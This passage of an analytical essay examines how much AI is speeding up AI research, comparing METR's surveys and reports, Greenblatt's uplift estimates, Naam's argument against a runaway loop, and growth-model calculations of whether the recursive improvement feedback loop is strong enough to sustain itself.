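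To compare two models, METR considered how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the extra compute. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge what counted as a match, using benchmarks and the models' economic value. METR suspects that some participants still understood the question differently. The median answers were:

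| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches that level would resolve most of the disagreement. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 18 people, whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

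The forecasts changed much less when participants supposed that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another doubted that RE-Bench captures the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires. The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

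These conditions all concern what AI can do by itself, not how much it helps people. In its summary of the survey, METR doesn't mention its developer trial or give any estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. The summary refers to the recent release of GPT-5, so METR finished it after the trial came out, but METR doesn't report when participants answered or whether anyone revised a forecast. The survey therefore provides no evidence that the trial changed anyone's forecast.

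A different view of the trial might not have changed the answers much. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly, so most of the speedup would have to come from software. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, as Redwood Research assumes, tripling the overall pace requires quadrupling the pace of software progress. Under Redwood's formula, that takes a labor uplift of about 12x, or anywhere from 7x to about 100x with the other exponents it finds plausible. Compared with uplifts that large, the difference between AI making developers a fifth slower and a fifth faster in 2025 is small, and it matters little unless a forecaster extrapolates from the figure. The answers depend far more on how well labor can make up for a shortage of chips.

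The deadline is demanding too. If the whole two-year period has to fall before 2029, it must start by the beginning of 2027. The threefold pace is an average over the period, so if progress ran at 2x throughout 2027, it would have to run at 4x throughout 2028.

METR later found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, a different baseline from the survey's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Epoch AI sees benchmark results improving faster from early 2024. Twice the pace of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be well over twice the pace of the six years before. But METR's finding covers one company's benchmark scores, and the survey asked about effective compute.

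### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published figures for the speedup inside AI companies. His views have also influenced the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date after talking to Greenblatt in August 2025, and a year later took account of Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x.

Greenblatt explained his own revision that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He didn't mention METR's trial or estimate the current speedup.

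Greenblatt reasoned from time horizons. At the start of the year, he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant 50% time horizons of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, and he expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially only around then, and he expected it to take roughly two more years before AI could do all research engineering. By Greenblatt's account, Kokotajlo put the chance that the horizon trend would steepen before then at about 35%, while Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%.

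Greenblatt did put numbers on the current speedup in April 2026. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) has his estimates from just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and he revised them in his response to Anthropic's 4x survey. The table adds a forecast from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

| Period | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
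| Start of 2026 | research engineering | 1.4x |
| Start of April 2026 | research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x |
| Start of April 2026 | overall AI progress | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| April 2026, after the announcement | research engineering | 1.75x |
| April 2026, after the announcement | AI R&D labor | 1.55x |
| Early 2027 (forecast) | research engineering at leading companies | about 2x |

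Research engineering is broader than coding because it includes deciding what to build, designing the code and meeting with other engineers, but it is narrower than AI R&D labor.

Greenblatt cited no productivity study for the April figures. He offered the first set as best guesses, mostly without arguing for them. With the second set, he added that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would probably estimate a labor uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

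He explains why many people give higher numbers. Like METR, he thinks they estimate how long their current work would take without AI, although they have moved toward tasks that AI does well or that they couldn't have done without it. He guesses that this work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. His own estimate of 1.6x falls within the range of medians that METR's 349 technical workers gave for value, 1.4x to 2x. This is modest support, because both are matters of opinion.

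Neither of Greenblatt's April posts mentions METR's 2025 trial, but his description of AI companies suggests why the slowdown might not apply there. He says researchers typically run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects that an AI can understand reasonably well, and that unreliable code is often not a disaster. Large codebases and unreliable AI output were among the likely causes of the slowdown in METR's trial. Greenblatt does see some of the same problems at AI companies. He thinks code written with AI is generally sloppier, and that it is more common for nobody to understand well how it works.

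The rise from 1.4x to 1.6x in three months implies that uplift minus one doubles about every five months, the same doubling time Kokotajlo chose in August. But the estimates are too rough to confirm this, since a January figure of 1.5x would make the doubling time 11 months. Greenblatt attributes the rise to better models and tools, and to people learning to use them and changing what they work on. A trial that assigns AI use after developers have listed their tasks would miss much of the gain from choosing different work.

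Greenblatt uses uplift mainly as a sign of how capable AI already is. If he came to believe that labor uplift was 4x, he would cut his median time until AI matches people at AI research and development from five years to about two and a half. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought, and little from expecting somewhat faster progress. A forecaster who only raised the starting speed in a simulation would miss most of this effect.

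### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Futurist and novelist Ramez Naam interprets the evidence as showing little acceleration in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

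A simple example, which isn't Naam's own calculation, illustrates such a shortfall. Suppose a feedback loop has a strength of 1 if each improvement in AI speeds up research just enough to produce another improvement of the same size. A loop that is five times too weak has a strength of 0.2, so each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, and the total comes to 1.25 times the original improvement. At a strength of 0.1, the total is 1.11 times the original. Feedback this weak makes progress 11% to 25% faster but doesn't keep accelerating it.

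Greenblatt's April estimate for overall progress, 1.15x to 1.2x, is within that range, so the two forecasters may hardly disagree about the current speedup. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, which also published Naam's essay, summarizes one of Naam's arguments as the claim that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of research. Greenblatt's view in April was similar. He guessed that, on a representative sample of a company's engineering tasks, weighted by value, AI matched the company's own engineers on work that took them about five hours.

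Greenblatt saw research engineering speed up over three months, whereas Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress as a whole was accelerating. Both observations can be true because they concern different things. An overall speedup of 1.2x is hard to detect in benchmark scores, and Naam suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. If research became hard enough that the same effort produced a sixth less progress, a 1.2x speedup would leave the pace unchanged, even though researchers would be slower without AI.

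The main disagreement is over how strongly faster research will feed back into progress. Greenblatt expects a substantial acceleration once AI can reliably do much longer tasks. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. According to Noahpinion, he argues that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the one before, and that continued acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam discussed the diminishing returns from having many AI agents do research in parallel.

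Data on today's loop can't settle this, because the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. In the simple equation behind Davidson's model, AI's contribution to the growth of research input is proportional to the share of tasks automated. If AI now does 10% to 20% of research tasks, full automation would make its contribution 5 to 10 times as large, the same factor that Naam finds missing. His argument about parallel agents is a reason to expect a smaller increase, since full automation would largely mean running more of them.

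### After METR's report on Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report challenged both forecasters. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7x as fast. If that is right, the increase in speed was two to five times as large as in Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15x to 1.3x.

The report also counts against Naam's statement that progress wasn't accelerating, though much of the evidence wasn't public when he wrote. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise steady. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Todd had judged earlier in the year that AI probably wasn't making researchers productive enough for a large acceleration. He responded to the report by extrapolating Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, AI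 would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

METR's result might still overstate the change. Infobae reports two of METR's caveats: the capability index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Greenblatt had similarly written in April that AI did much better on easily checked tasks than on typical work inside a company. He also expected Anthropic to gain more from AI than OpenAI, because he thought it had better internal models for engineering and used them better. Naam's conclusions from OpenAI's data and METR's from Anthropic's could therefore both be accurate. One reader disagreed with Greenblatt about the models, having found OpenAI's stronger on difficult engineering and mathematics.

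Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Naam's main claim could still hold at a faster pace, because a loop can double the speed of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the review and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. In the simple example, a steady speedup of 1.7x corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4. That loop would have to become about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Naam estimated 5 to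 10 times in September.

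## Growth models: is the feedback loop already strong enough?

Naam estimated that the loop between better AI and faster AI research is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. Growth economists also use equations to study whether a gain in AI capability raises research productivity enough to bring the next gain sooner. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI's ability to improve itself outweighs the diminishing returns to research.

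In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question with recent data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with a fixed supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because research could still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good took a stronger view in 1965, arguing that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

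### The growth equation

The model builds on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. $R$ is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in METR's simpler timelines model. If research effort stays constant, growth slows as $S$ rises.

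AI gives software a second way to affect its own growth. Better software produces more capable models, which add to research effort. Let $e$ be the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Let $k$ be the number of points gained when software efficiency rises 2.718-fold. A 1% improvement in software then raises research effort by about $e \times k$ percent, and growth speeds up by itself if

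$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times e \times k > 1$$

The left-hand side is the loop strength from the earlier example about Naam's estimate. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Any of the three terms can change over time, so an acceleration can start and later fade.

### The 2026 calibration

The first term, $\lambda/\beta$, is the return to research. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each been tripling every year, which makes the return 1.

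They use $k = 6.5$, from a regression of models' ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that doubling software efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute does, by about 4.5 ECI points.

With these values, $e$ has to exceed 1/6.5, which means research effort has to grow by about 15% per ECI point, or double every 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

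Nobody has measured $e$. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the hardest of the three terms to estimate because uplift studies don't report how productivity changes with capability. They make a rough estimate from the uplift at two points in time. The first is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. They take the uplift then to be roughly zero because the available estimates weren't conclusively positive, and they cite METR's 2025 trial as an influential study that found a negative effect. For the second, they use the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview, though they think this figure is very likely too high.

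Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading a fourfold increase over 16 points gives $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 9% per point. Since this is below 15%, they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

This calculation combines figures for two different models, the 4x for Mythos Preview and the 16 points for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the return per point was lower than 9%. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

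### Trying lower and higher figures

The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of today's uplift, always starting from no effect and spreading the gain over 16 points. The third column treats researchers' labor as the only input to research, as the original comparison does. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output should rise by less than labor productivity because labor is only one input. The last column accounts for this by applying Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 to labor.

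| Uplift today | Increase per ECI point | Loop strength, labor only | Loop strength, labor at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2x | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 4x | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 12x | 15.5% | 1.01 | 0.56 |

The first two rows are the lowest and highest median gains in value that METR found among technical workers. Kwa separately argues for an uplift of at least 2x at Anthropic. The company reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and he calculates that this implies an uplift above 2x in every model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

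Only the 12x figure from Anthropic's October polls reaches the threshold, and only if labor is all that matters. The staff polled were describing an unreleased model, presumably more capable than Opus 4.8. If that model scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the loop strength would be 0.81. By this calculation, the conclusion holds for any plausible productivity figure.

A lower starting value makes the feedback loop look stronger because today's uplift then represents a larger increase. Starting from the 0.84x in METR's trial instead of 1x raises the return from 8.7% to 9.8% per point. In this calculation, evidence that AI helped less in early 2025 is therefore a reason to think that AI's contribution grows faster with capability, whereas the AI Futures Project treated such evidence as a reason to forecast later dates.

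The average over 16 points also understates the current return if the return is rising. Cunningham and colleagues think it probably is, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Suppose uplift was 1.04x with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and is 4x now, and that uplift minus one grew by a constant percentage per ECI point. The average increase in productivity would still be about 8% per point, but the latest point would have added 20%. That would make the current loop strength 1.3, above the threshold.

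This result depends on the starting value. If uplift in early 2025 was 1.2x instead of 1.04x, the current loop strength is 0.83, and few trials could distinguish those two values. The result also depends on uplift having reached 4x. If it has risen from 1.04x to only 2x, the latest point added 10%, for a loop strength of 0.65. Giving labor a weight of 0.55 lowers even the loop strength of 1.3 to 0.72. The conclusion therefore holds under most combinations of assumptions, but by a much smaller margin than the averages suggest.

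The pace of software progress matters as much as the productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 3x a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but they also list one of 10x for all of software. With 10x, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The average return of 9% from the 4x poll would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

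The 10x figure doesn't fit well with the other numbers, though. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If software efficiency also triples each year, a $k$ of 6.5 implies that the ECI rises by about 17 points a year, close to the 15 points that the AI Futures Project uses. If software efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the ECI should rise by about 25 points. Lowering that to 15 requires a $k$ of about 3.9, which gives a loop strength of 0.72 for a 4x uplift.

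### A one-off gain and a growing one

Two forecasters can agree that AI makes researchers 2x as productive today and still expect very different futures. One of them might expect the figure to stay at 2x. Growth economists call this a level effect because research effort is twice as high as it would otherwise be but grows no faster than before. The company's lead levels off, as in the earlier example of a permanent doubling of research effort. With a return to research of 1 and software efficiency tripling every year, the lead never exceeds about seven and a half months.

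The other forecaster might think that uplift rises with every ECI point. AI then adds to the growth of research effort, and software progress stays faster for as long as uplift keeps rising. If training compute is fixed while researchers and their experimental chips keep growing in number, a loop strength of 0.28, the table's figure for 2x, would eventually make software progress about 1.4 times as fast as those inputs alone would. The company's lead would keep increasing, even though the loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

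A typical developer trial compares people with and without the AI tools of one period. It therefore measures uplift at only one level of capability, which isn't enough to decide between these forecasters. For example, the finding that developers completed 26% more tasks with Copilot is compatible with both a constant uplift and one that doubles every few months.

Repeating a trial with newer tools would measure the change in uplift if the same kinds of people and tasks took part. METR's follow-up did not meet this condition because developers and tasks with high expected uplift dropped out. This problem gets worse as AI improves. A trial that misses 10% of the potential gain in one year and half of it in the next would understate the growth of uplift, which the equation requires as an input.

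Surveys that ask the same people about two dates avoid part of this problem. The technical workers in METR's survey put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. If the ECI rose 15 points in that year, the effect grew 2.9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.19. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies 1.5% per point and a strength of 0.10. Both strengths happen to fall within the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that corresponds to Naam's estimate.

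Cunningham and colleagues most want a randomized trial that measures how much extra capability adds to productivity. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, published two months later, comes close. It found a 1.8x speedup, but the implications for the loop depend on how far apart the two models are on the ECI. A gap of 3.8 points would mean an increase of 15% per point, right at the threshold, while a gap of ten points would mean only 6%. The pilot's task, speeding up a training script, may also be easier for AI than most research.

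### Where the loop could weaken

The return to AI research effort could fall as companies spend more on it. In July 2026, METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated the cost of human work at roughly $2,500 for each further 1% speedup, a very uncertain figure based partly on interviews with two contributors.

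METR let six AI models work on the same problem, with up to $10,000 each to spend on running the model and its experiments. It estimated that AI and people would achieve the same improvement at a budget between $0 and $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars, which they compare to picking low-hanging fruit. If other research works the same way, running more AI researchers adds little, and the feedback loop depends on making each one more capable. However, the contest is a hard test because people had already found dozens of improvements.

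AI may also speed up only part of the work. Say training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can help improve just one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so software efficiency could at most double. The acceleration would then be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a spurt could raise benchmark scores without much effect on other kinds of work.

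The value of $k$ is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If some of those algorithms help only when training compute also grows, software improvements alone would raise capability by less than 6.5 points for each 2.718-fold gain. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their computing power was growing. If it were fixed, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

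### Other growth models

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had already tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace experiment compute with labor. They used variation in the relative prices of the two. If companies buy far more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, compute and labor are good substitutes, but if the mix hardly changes, research needs both.

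The value of further uplift could depend heavily on how easily labor and chips substitute for each other. If they combine as in Redwood Research's formula, raising labor uplift from 4x to 12x increases research effort by 83%. With the same weights but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1, the increase is only 18%. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's results as inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs get larger. Whitfill and Wu's estimate doesn't include a figure for how much AI helps researchers today, so developer studies neither support nor undermine it.

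*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models several feedback loops. In one, more capable AI can bring in more money, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. The paper uses a matrix of the effect of each input on the growth of every other. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds one. This condition can be applied to any set of effects, so it does not fix the size of today's productivity gain.

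Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in their theory but leave them out of their calibration because they expect the loops to be slower than the research loop. Figures from the AI Futures Project suggest that this omission could matter for a single company. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. With a $k$ of 6.5, tenfold more training compute adds 15 points. If higher capability caused all of that revenue growth, and training spending rose in proportion to revenue, this loop alone would have a strength of about 1.

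That is surely too high. Revenue also grows as customers adopt existing models, investors pay for much of the spending, and chip production can't expand tenfold on demand. But if capability accounts for even half of the revenue growth, the strength is 0.5. Adding the 0.56 that the 4x poll implies for research brings the total to just above 1. With labor counted at 0.55, the total is about 0.8. The paper's conclusion therefore applies only to AI's contribution to research. A company that reinvests its revenue could be nearer to the threshold.

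The distinction matters for interpreting METR's November report on Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, says some skeptics attributed Anthropic's faster progress to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but a company also uses chips to run experiments and AI researchers. If chips for those uses explain part of the acceleration, the research loop is weaker than the doubled pace suggests. But to the extent that AI revenue paid for them, the spending belongs to the wider loop in Davidson and his co-authors' model.

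According to Hyperdimensional, a few days before METR's report Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting that definition wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a company that adds enough chips and researchers each year could make two years of progress in one while the strength of its research feedback loop remained well below 1.
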